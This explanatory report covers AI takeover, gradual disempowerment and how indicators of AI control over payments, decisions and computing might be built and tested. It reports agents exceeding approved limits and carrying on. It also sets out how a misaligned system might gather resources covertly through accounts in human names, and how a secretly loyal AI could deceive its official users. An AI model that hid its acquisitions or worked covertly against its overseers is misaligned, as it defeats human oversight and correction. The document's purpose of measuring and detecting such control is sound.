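# Tracking how much economic and infrastructural control AI systems accumulate

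## What would it mean for AI systems to gain control, and what signs would it leave?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, order goods, move money and draft decisions for companies and public bodies. Some researchers fear that people could lose power to such systems, suddenly or gradually. A few have proposed tracking indicators, which are repeated measurements, of the share of payments, assets, code, computing capacity and decisions that AI systems direct, and how fast that share rises. If people lost power gradually, these indicators might show some of the change while people could still act on it. But a high share does not show whether AI systems are in control, because people could also be in control and using AI to get things done.

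### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain power against people's wishes and people can no longer take it back. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the usual argument that this could happen. Engineers build some AI systems to pursue goals because such systems are useful, and training may produce them even when nobody planned it. Power here means anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money. A system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to acquire money, technology and influence, a tendency known as power-seeking. If the systems also outnumber people, outperform them in many fields and already run parts of the economy and the armed forces, an attempt to take over might succeed. Bales, a philosopher, does not expect AI systems to seek power insatiably, and he calls the existing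 arguments speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

AI systems could gain control gradually without plotting to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do the formal means of influence that rest on it, such as voting and consumer choice. People lose influence through many separate decisions to delegate, each of which may look sensible to whoever makes it. In a scenario from *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human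 traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy.

Economic growth can hide a shift of control from people to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to look after themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Survivors who had lost both could still be numerous and prosperous.

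Takeover and gradual disempowerment give people different reasons to measure AI control early. Early measurements might reveal a potential takeover while the system is still gathering resources and people can still stop it, though a capable system might leave no sign until it was too late. Gradual disempowerment would happen through many small decreases in human control rather than a single event, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect these decreases before they have ceded authority. Because each decrease could look harmless, only measurements repeated over years could show the trend.

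### Adoption, delegation and control

A grocer who buys stock for three shops might at first ask a chatbot to forecast next week's milk sales, read the answer and send the orders herself. This is adoption, which means using AI for a task, regardless of who decides the outcome.

Next she sets up an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools over several steps. She connects it to her suppliers' ordering pages and to a payment card. These connections are action tools, which is software an agent uses to change something outside itself, for instance by sending a payment or editing a file. The agent may order from five approved suppliers and spend up to £2,000 a week, and she can switch it off. This is delegation, in which a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) lets an AI system choose or act within set limits. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis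 of agents that operate inside people's accounts on digital platforms, describes this kind of authority as revocable and limited in scope. The agent represents the account holder and cannot exceed the permissions she already has.

Two years later the agent picks the suppliers, the quantities and the prices. The employee who knew the wholesalers has left, and the contracts, shelf plans and delivery slots all run through the agent. The grocer signs a weekly summary that she can no longer judge, and going back to manual ordering would leave her shelves half empty for a month. The agent now has control over her purchasing, because its choices determine what the shop buys and she could not or would not reverse them. If a survey had asked whether her business uses AI, she would have answered "yes" at every stage. Her payment records would look much the same whether she had delegated purchasing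 to the agent or lost control of it.

The grocer's signature still has some legal force. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective say over what is decided. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) takes this distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole and applies it to AI advice in companies. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain it while managers keep the formal sign-off.

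How serious this is depends on revocability, meaning how quickly and easily people can take back what they have delegated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies such incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The grocer's bad month falls well short of both. Other definitions use different thresholds. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that some require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear way to regain control.

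Engineers have a settled vocabulary for controlling a machine, but it fits a government or a family business badly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose a wider definition: control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, which are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They call whatever sets the goals an entity and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. An entity in control needs four things:

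- It can set its goals and change them later.
- Its system runs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system has enough capacity and flexibility to deal with what gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety.
- The goals of the system's parts agree well enough with the overall goal.

On this definition, the grocer may still be in control after handing over every order. If the shops stock what she wants, and the stock changes when she changes her mind, she sets and gets her goals. The number of orders the agent places doesn't matter. It would be a sign of lost control if she could no longer judge the weekly summary, because her sensing would have failed, or if she wanted to sell local cheese and could not get the agent to do it. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. She might have lost control over which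 yoghurt she sells but kept control over whether to open a fourth shop.

People can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts that have to sift through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence become less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system decides the cases. An indicator of how much AI systems direct would miss this kind of loss.

### Why power for AI need not be power lost by people

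A rising AI share of wealth or activity does not necessarily mean that humans are losing power, because, as Bales shows, that inference depends on an ambiguity in the word "power". Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. Domination always disempowers the dominated party. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich and influential while patients gain years of healthy life. The standard argument about power-seeking rests on the usefulness of resources for reaching goals, so it concerns power-to and does not directly imply human disempowerment.

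Filling the gap requires further claims about the world. Besides domination, Bales describes two ways people might lose: incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a decent daily life, and disenfranchisement, the loss of humanity's say over the direction of civilisation. AI systems might take resources that people need, or seek power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. The second motive requires systems strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and it may not exist. Such a system would also need to gain more from force than from trade, but fighting is risky and people would have AI systems of their own. The severe outcomes mostly require goals that span long periods and large scales. For example, a system whose goal is to give advice on one share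 trade within the next minute has little use for the rest of the economy.

The three kinds of loss can also occur separately. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well on them, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have little say in the broadest course of events, even if nobody were incapacitated.

Figures on the money and computing capacity that AI systems control, or the tasks they perform, describe power-to at most. Measuring disempowerment also requires evidence of whether people can still get food, housing and work, and whether their votes, orders and objections still change what happens.

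### Three routes and their traces

Power could move in at least three ways, and each would leave a different record.

A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers and users intended, might acquire resources covertly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists capabilities that would help it do so, including evading oversight, persuasion, cyberattacks and "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources". It reports that evidence for all of these capabilities is growing, but that they remain insufficient for a loss of control. It also notes that agents in projects such as Conway and Moltbook already keep themselves running with money they earn through cryptocurrency transfers. These agents earn money openly, because people chose to release them.

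An AI system that acquired resources covertly would have reason to hold accounts in human names and keep its transactions ordinary, so the AI share in economic statistics could stay flat while its resources grew. Better signs to look for are computing bills that match no known job, unexplained accounts and reports of security incidents. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports, published between January 2025 and September 2026, in which AI agents acted beyond their approved limits. In 13 of them the agents carried on rather than stopping, and in 20 the surrounding computer environment allowed the out-of-scope action to take effect. Because the audit covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, it shows that such behaviour can leave traces but not how often it leaves none. Exceeding approved limits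 also falls far short of pursuing power, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) judges that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda contrary to their users' instructions.

Open delegation under competition would leave the opposite record, with plenty of evidence and little alarm. Firms would advertise their use of AI, spending by agents would rise, staff who used to check decisions would leave, and people would overrule AI recommendations less and less often. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that these trends would be smooth. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like other writers on gradual scenarios, include the feedback that reinforces a trend but omit the feedback that slows it, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks strikes, bans and political movements would slow or reverse the trend. If he is right,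 an indicator that rises for five years is weaker grounds for extrapolation than it looks, and signs of resistance belong in the record too. Jedlička also draws on the view in economic sociology that an index can help create what it is meant to measure. A published "AI share of decisions" might alarm voters into resisting, or persuade lagging firms to catch up.

In the third route, a small group of executives, officials or officers could use AI systems to take power from everyone else. The systems would do exactly as they were told. Measures of AI activity might rise just as they would under open delegation, but the systems would be acting for this small group. One would expect ownership of AI systems and computing capacity to concentrate, fewer people to have the right to instruct the systems, and decisions to increasingly match those people's interests. Only this group could still revoke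 what had been delegated to the systems. An indicator that records an AI system's actions but not whom it acted for would not distinguish this route from open delegation.

### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains the best-known list of measures, grouped by the three areas of society it examines. The last column of the table gives a reason each measure could be high even if AI systems were not gaining control.

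| Area | Proposed measure | How it could be high with people still in control |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI share of gross domestic product (GDP), separate from the shares of labour and capital | Human owners direct the systems and spend the income |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Boards set the aims and overturn results they dislike |
| Economy | Scale of AI spending without human supervision | Tight limits and refunds bound every purchase |
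| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI systems mainly create | People commission the content and choose among it freely |
| Culture | Prevalence and depth of personal relationships between people and AI systems | The relationships add to human ones |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for how far people can follow it | Legislators wrote complex laws long before AI |
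| Politics | Role of AI systems in legal processes, policy-making and security forces | Officials use the drafts and keep the decision |

For the first measure, Kulveit and colleagues want income generated by AI systems counted separately, because the argument about dependence rests on how much of the economy still needs people. National accountants can add up GDP as income, most of which goes to labour, as wages, or to capital, as profits and other returns to owners. Income from AI systems is currently counted in the capital share, along with the returns on buildings and lorries. A large AI share would show that production could go on with little human work, but not that AI systems owned or directed the proceeds.

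The cultural measures are hard to tie to control, but researchers have begun to collect evidence about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants. In some, assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users also treated the AI as an authority figure. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though the study could not establish why. Measuring how people relate to an assistant's advice gets closer to the question of control than counting the hours they spend with it.

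Kulveit and colleagues leave three problems open. Researchers do not know how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people from AI that displaces their influence. They also do not know the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically weak, so a reading of 30% or 60% on any of these measures has no agreed meaning. And they have no way to measure whether a countermeasure works.

Augmentation is hard to tell from displacement in every row of the table. The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would be glad of the help. It suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other social research on how people in a given sector use the systems. That would help, but interviews are slow and hard to repeat at the scale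 of a national survey, and people may not know how much they defer to the systems.

### How an indicator is built

Most of these measures are shares, each defined by a numerator, a denominator, a unit and a source. The choice of any one of these can greatly change the result.

The unit has perhaps the largest effect. Suppose that in one quarter the grocer's business places 1,000 orders. Her agent places 950 of them, for stock, at an average of £40. She places the other 50 herself, for refrigerators, a van and building work, at an average of £4,000. The agent accounts for 95% of orders by count. By value it accounts for £38,000 out of £238,000, or 16%. The two figures are linked by a simple identity:

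share by value = share by count × (average value of an AI transaction ÷ average value of all transactions)

In the grocer's case that is 0.95 × (£40 ÷ £238), or about 0.16. An agent's share by value can also be larger than its share by count. If clerks in a company's finance department pay 990 invoices of £100 each, while an agent makes ten transfers of £50,000, the agent's share is 1% by count and about 83% by value. The share by count is useful for tracking how often people are still involved, and the share by value for tracking how much money is at stake. Neither accounts for how hard a transaction would be to undo. A £500 purchase that locks a business into one supplier's software for ten years may matter more than a £50,000 transfer that a bank can recall the same afternoon.

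Value can be measured as a flow over a period, such as payments and trades, or as a stock held at a given moment, such as assets. An agent that buys and sells the same shares ten times in a day adds a lot to trading volume but ends the day with none of them.

A change in the denominator can change the AI share even when the same people and systems make the same decisions as before. If agents begin to buy weather data from one another thousands of times a day, for a fraction of a penny each time, the AI share of all payments by count will rise sharply, although people still make every decision they used to make. Restricting the denominator to kinds of payment that people also make would avoid this, but it would leave out new kinds that only AI systems make. For "major corporate decisions", the denominator is hard to define in the first place, since nobody keeps a list of them and two analysts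 would draw up different ones.

Calculating the numerator requires a rule for which decisions count as made by AI. A loose rule would include every decision for which an AI system drafted a recommendation. A strict rule would include only decisions that no person reviewed, so the grocer's purchasing would count as human because of her weekly signature. A better rule would depend on whether her review ever changes anything. An examiner could check this with a planted-error test, inserting AI recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches.

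Which of these rules an analyst can apply depends on the data source. An analyst who surveys businesses can ask whether a person signs off, but the answers describe formal authority and come from people who may not know how the software works. Logs from an ordering system can show that the grocer approved 400 recommendations in a row and spent four seconds on each. The company that runs the system holds those logs, and it may have commercial reasons to keep them private or publish only the flattering parts.

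## When an AI acts for a person, which of them is in control?

If a log shows that the grocer approved 400 orders in a row at four seconds each, she may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have become so reliable that four seconds is enough. The same doubt applies to people who let AI write all of their code, a case raised in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. A reader's comment under the post compares such tools to musical instruments. A piano does all the work of making the notes, but the pianist gets the music she wants, including music that no voice could produce. The post also describes a remote control for the universe with no explanation of the buttons. It too does all the work, and it could bring about nearly anything, but its owner cannot choose what.

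### Why a superior approves proposals she has not checked

Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the model behind the distinction between formal and real authority. In the model, a principal and a human subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects, which look identical until somebody studies them. At least one project is so harmful that neither would pick one at random.

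The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit B. The subordinate's favourite would bring him a private benefit b, such as a better career or easier work. If his favourite goes ahead, she earns αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her. Each makes an effort to learn the value of every project. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing.

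The principal has formal authority, so she may always overrule him. The model then has three possible outcomes:

1. With probability E, she is informed. She picks her own favourite, whatever he proposes, and earns B. She has both formal and real authority.
2. With probability (1 − E) × e, he is informed and she is not. He proposes his favourite. Doing nothing would earn her nothing, and choosing for herself could end in disaster, so she approves his proposal and earns αB on average. He has real authority.
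3. In the remaining cases neither is informed, and no project goes ahead.

Her expected payoff is therefore:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

A manager who becomes informed earns B instead of relying on her subordinate, a gain of (1 − αe)B. She studies the projects until the gain no longer justifies more effort. Suppose a human subordinate is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and α is 0.6. Becoming informed is then worth 70% of B to her. If she replaces him with an AI system with e = 0.95 and α = 0.9, it is worth only 14.5% of B. A sensible manager would therefore check the AI system's proposals much less often than the human's.

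Approving without checking can therefore be rational, and it serves her well as long as α really is high. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but a real manager has to estimate it, largely by checking. If a software update lowered α after she had stopped checking, nothing would prompt her to start again.

In the model, a human subordinate studies the projects less when his principal is likely to overrule him, so she can gain by intervening less. An AI system with no stake in the outcome works equally hard whether or not anyone overrules it, which removes one reason for leaving it alone. If the system did have aims of its own, it might have reason to keep its principal uninformed. A subordinate in the model gains from making the principal's research easier only if β, the fraction of his private benefit he can expect when she picks her favourite project, is greater than e, the probability that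 he is informed. This gain shrinks as e rises, and a system that is informed 95% of the time would need a β above 0.95 to gain at all.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority to subordinates, because both make it harder for the superior to study each decision. AI systems can make both worse by producing more recommendations than a human team could, and producing them faster.

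Whether a person controls an AI system also depends on how much she would lose by stopping it. A principal may let a subordinate act first and keep the right to stop him, as a legislature does when it can impeach a president. She will use that right only when she would gain more than she would lose. As a company dismisses the staff who used to do an AI system's work, it would lose more by stopping the system. If that loss exceeds anything the company could gain, it will never stop the system, even though it still has the right to.

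In one version of the model, an uninformed principal still has some power because she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project. The evidence must be what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify herself. If an AI system gives a fluent explanation that she cannot verify, she has only its suggestion to rely on.

### Two bank branches with the same approval rate

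At a hypothetical bank, an AI system recommends whether to grant each loan at two branches, and officers at each branch can override it. Branch A's officers override it when they find real mistakes, while Branch B's officers override it at random, perhaps because the bank expects occasional overrides.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 375 | 375 |
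| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 300 | about 11 |
| Overrides that spoil a correct recommendation | 0 | about 289 |
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 75 | about 364 |

On average, 300 random overrides would correct about 11 mistakes (300 × 375 ÷ 10,000). Branch B's officers leave 364 mistakes in place and add 289 of their own, so the branch makes more bad decisions than it would without them.

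The override rate is 3% at both branches, so the bank can't learn any of this from it. The rate also falls when the AI system improves. If the system made only ten mistakes in 10,000 recommendations, a perfect officer would override it ten times and look idle. The bank could try to count how many overrides were right, but a loan can take years to go bad, and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

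Testing officers with planted mistakes gives an answer sooner. Branch A's officers catch 80% of real mistakes, so they should reject about 80 of 100 planted ones, while Branch B's should reject about three. Chance would usually keep Branch A's count between 72 and 88 and Branch B's below eight, so a single round is enough to tell the branches apart. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, the officers must not know which cases are tests, and the examiner has to withdraw every planted case before it affects a customer.

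Another comment under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* replies that such tests focus on mistakes that are expected and easy to stage, and miss institutional reasons why oversight fails. A bank might act on a fault too late, or not at all because acting would expose it to liability. An examiner can detect some of these failures by tracking what happens to each planted mistake after the officer reviews it. Suppose Branch A's officers reject 80 of the 100, but head office has to confirm each rejection and confirms only 30 before the deadline. Then 70 wrong decisions would go through, including 50 that officers had rejected. Even this longer test would show little about how the bank would respond to a real fault that was embarrassing or expensive, because everyone involved would learn afterwards that it was a test.

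### A control share

The results of planted-error tests can feed into an indicator that measures something closer to control than adoption figures do:

control share = sum of (v × d) ÷ sum of v

Here v is the value of a decision, and d is the chance that a wrong AI choice would stand. The sums cover every decision of a given kind, and d is zero for decisions people make without AI. If all the loans are the same size, the control share is 0.20 at Branch A and 0.97 at Branch B. If the AI system handled only half of each branch's lending by value, both figures would halve.

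Weighting by value matters when people check some decisions more carefully than others. Suppose a branch receives 9,000 applications for £10,000 each and 1,000 for £200,000 each. Its officers study the large ones but barely check the small ones, so d is 0.1 for large applications and 0.9 for small ones. Counting each application equally gives a control share of 0.82. Weighting by value gives (£90 million × 0.9 + £200 million × 0.1) ÷ £290 million, or about 0.35.

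Even with better data, the formula would treat decisions separately, so it would understate the danger if thousands of organisations relied on the same flawed system, as could happen with widely shared investment software such as BlackRock's Aladdin. It also requires somebody to judge which choices are wrong. An AI system that proposed only acceptable loans could still steer lending towards one industry or town, and a reviewer would find no mistakes to correct. Similarly, the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has real authority because his favourite project is usually acceptable to his boss, even though she would have picked a different one.

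### What the records of a coding agent show

The most detailed public record of how people supervise AI agents is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which sells such an agent. The paper analyses millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, for which the company can follow whole sessions. The other is the interface through which customers connect their own products to Anthropic's models. From this second source, Anthropic sampled 998,481 single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message, but could not link them into longer tasks. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the records.

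People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. It also acknowledges that experienced users may have been giving the agent harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions anyway.

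The median turn of unattended work lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff intervened less because the agent failed less, it isn't obvious that they lost control of it.

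Across customers' products, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool uses, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, the company could not see customers' later reviews. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Nearly half of the tool uses were for software engineering, where people can easily test the output, so the pattern may not hold in medicine or law.

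A few months later, Anthropic tested whether people would catch a bad action, which none of these figures measures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how a research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode, in which an automatic check screens the agent's actions, caught 89%. A likely cause of the testers' low rate is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

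The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. And Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that auto mode resists attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

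In the control share, d was about 0.86 with human review and 0.11 with the automatic check. A company could therefore lower its control share by removing people from the process. That might well make its software safer, but people would then depend on one automated system to restrain another. An indicator of human control should report two values of d, one for mistakes that any safeguard would stop and one for mistakes that people would stop.

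Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026, so a rise in automatic approval after that date may reflect the new default more than users' growing trust.

### Prediction, reversal and asking people

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that people are less empowered when they are less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. It contrasts an artist, who can realise a particular vision with a brush, with someone who prompts an image generator and mostly chooses among the results. An examiner could ask loan officers to predict the AI system's recommendations on 100 new applications, or to say how those recommendations would change if the bank told it to give less weight to income. Officers who answered the second question correctly would know how to steer the system. Prediction alone is weak evidence of control,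 though, since a prisoner can predict exactly when the guard will lock the door. An owner who hires an excellent buyer also expects some purchases to surprise her, which doesn't mean she has lost control.

The bank can test revocability with a drill in which it switches the AI system off for a week and records how long the officers take to resume lending, what it costs and how many decisions get worse. Ten officers reading 10,000 applications at 20 minutes each would need about 42 working days, provided they still knew how to assess them. The drill gives evidence about the bank's willingness to switch the system off as well as its ability, because a bank that keeps postponing the drill has shown how expensive it thinks reversal would be. But one bank's drill could go well only because its competitors kept their systems running and could take the customers it turned away, so it would not show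 whether the whole industry could switch off at once.

The easiest test is to ask people whether they are in control, but there is direct evidence that their answers can mislead. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers believed that the tools only supported managers' decisions, when in practice the tools were making decisions on their own. In one case study, managers had been trained to review every score, but they concentrated on applicants the software had marked green and barely glanced at those marked red before rejecting them.

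People affected by a decision can supply better evidence if they are asked about events. A rejected applicant may not know whether software turned her down, but she knows whether she appealed, whether anyone replied and whether the outcome changed. If hundreds of applicants appeal and no decision ever changes, either the original decisions were remarkably good or nobody with the authority to change them is reading the appeals. Submitting test appeals that clearly deserve to succeed would show which explanation is right.

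### When the law treats a score as the decision

European courts have to answer a version of this question when they apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the result.

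An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar arrangement in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied it with negative information about her. She asked how the agency had calculated her score, and it cited trade secrecy and replied that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejects this defence. It applies three conditions:

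- There must be a decision, a word the court reads broadly enough to include a credit score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing, as the calculation of the score did.
- It must affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Where a score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit, producing the score counts as the decision. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the agency that produced the score could say it had only done preparatory work, and the bank generally would not know how the agency had reached the score.

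Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counts as a decision because of the factual finding about banks' refusals. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the case went back to the German court to establish whether the scores had in fact played a determining role. The judgment gives no percentage for this.

A court that looked only at how often officers follow the system could not tell the two branches apart, because officers follow it 97% of the time in both. That may not matter for the applicant's rights, since she deserves an explanation of her score regardless of how alert the loan officer was. But anyone counting how often people are still in control needs to distinguish the two branches.

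UK law now uses a standard closer to the planted-error test. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and the ICO looks for a person who can influence the result before it takes effect and who has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO found that applicants in a single recruitment round could be treated differently, with a manager weighing up the successful ones and approving the rejection of the others without real review. An examiner who planted mistakes only among the green applicants would rate this process highly. To find the problem, she would have to plant a strong applicant with a red score.

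The legal definition can also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states has since dropped the proposal. If a public register of automated decisions relied on the legal definition, any change to that definition would change what the register covered, even if no organisation changed how it makes decisions.

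### A few people behind the system

A control share of 0.97 at Branch B means that the loan officers rarely stop a wrong choice, but other people may still be able to. Suppose that only the bank's chief executive and two engineers can change the AI system's instructions, and that they have told it to favour borrowers who do business with companies the chief executive owns. The officers would approve 97% of recommendations and miss nearly every planted mistake, just as they would if the system were pursuing an aim of its own. But the chief executive could reverse the policy the same day by editing the instructions.

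The value of d therefore depends on who objects. It is 0.97 for the officers but may be close to zero for the chief executive. An AI system is in control only if d is high for everybody, including those at the top. If d is high for everybody except a few insiders, those insiders are in control.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains why AI might give a small group of people extreme power. Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate, and Amazon currently needs about 1.5 million. A small group with a large AI workforce would no longer have to persuade those people that its plans were acceptable. A government might train military systems to be loyal to a head of state instead of the law. Developers might also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to work for its official users but covertly serves someone else. According to the article, competition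 between AI companies or wide access to capable models might keep power spread out, but some of the same dynamics could allow either a misaligned AI or the people controlling an AI to seize power.

To tell the two apart, an examiner could begin with records of who can change a system's instructions, retrain it or switch it off. She could then have each group request a change in policy and see whether the system's decisions change to match. The table shows what she might find at the bank.

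| Evidence | Officers in control | A few insiders in control | AI system in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Planted mistakes that officers stop | Most | Few | Few |
| Policy changes that officers request | Take effect | Take effect only if the insiders agree | Have no lasting effect |
| Policy changes that insiders request | Take effect within the bank's rules | Take effect | Have no lasting effect, or only repeat what the system proposed |
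| Who gains when lending departs from stated policy | Nobody in particular | The insiders | No identifiable person or group |

The examiner should also run planted-error tests on the insiders. A chief executive may issue all the instructions but take each one from a strategy that the AI system drafted and that she cannot assess. She is then in the same position as the officers below her, even though she would appear in the access records as the person in charge.

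An AI with a secret loyalty is the hardest case, because it would resist correction by its official users just as a misaligned AI would. The two would differ in whether some hidden person could redirect the AI and in who kept benefiting. The developer's training records might show which kind it was, if outsiders could see them. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI systems advising a government council quietly favour the company that built them, leaving traces too subtle for less advanced models to detect. An auditor would then need models about as capable as the ones she was examining, and the company under suspicion might be the only supplier.

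## How much money do AI systems spend, trade and manage?

Estimates of how much money AI systems spend, trade and manage depend heavily on what analysts count. Payment records give the amount, date and source account, but the account nearly always belongs to a person or company, and the records seldom show whether a person, a simple program or an AI system chose to pay. Payments that agents make from digital wallets probably total tens of millions of dollars. A broader count could include the large share of the world's trades that computer programs place, and the more than $20 trillion held by institutions that use a single company's software to help them invest.

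### How an agent pays

An agent can pay with a card credential that has limits, or from a wallet whose key it holds. For card payments, the payment network issues the agent a substitute card number, and the card's issuer can refuse any payment outside the limits the cardholder has set. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report that the trading firm Keyrock produced with several companies in the business, describes how Visa has adapted its card system to supply such credentials. Google's AP2 system lets users authorise an agent to spend for them by signing digital mandates. Shops can also add their own limits. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

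A wallet works more like cash. It holds stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to stay worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar, on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. Anyone who has the wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend what is in it. The best-known system for agents that pay this way is x402, a protocol developed at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* sets out how a payment works:

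1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with a request for payment.
3. The agent sends stablecoins on the blockchain.
4. It repeats its request with proof of payment, and the server supplies the forecast.

Card payments carry a fixed fee of roughly 30 cents, so it makes no sense to buy a three-cent forecast by card. Asking a person to approve each payment also makes little sense. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that if users took 5 to 15 seconds to approve each of the 2.89 million payments in one month, the approvals would take 4,000 to 12,000 hours. At $25 an hour, each approval would cost 3 to 10 cents, more than the value of many of the payments.

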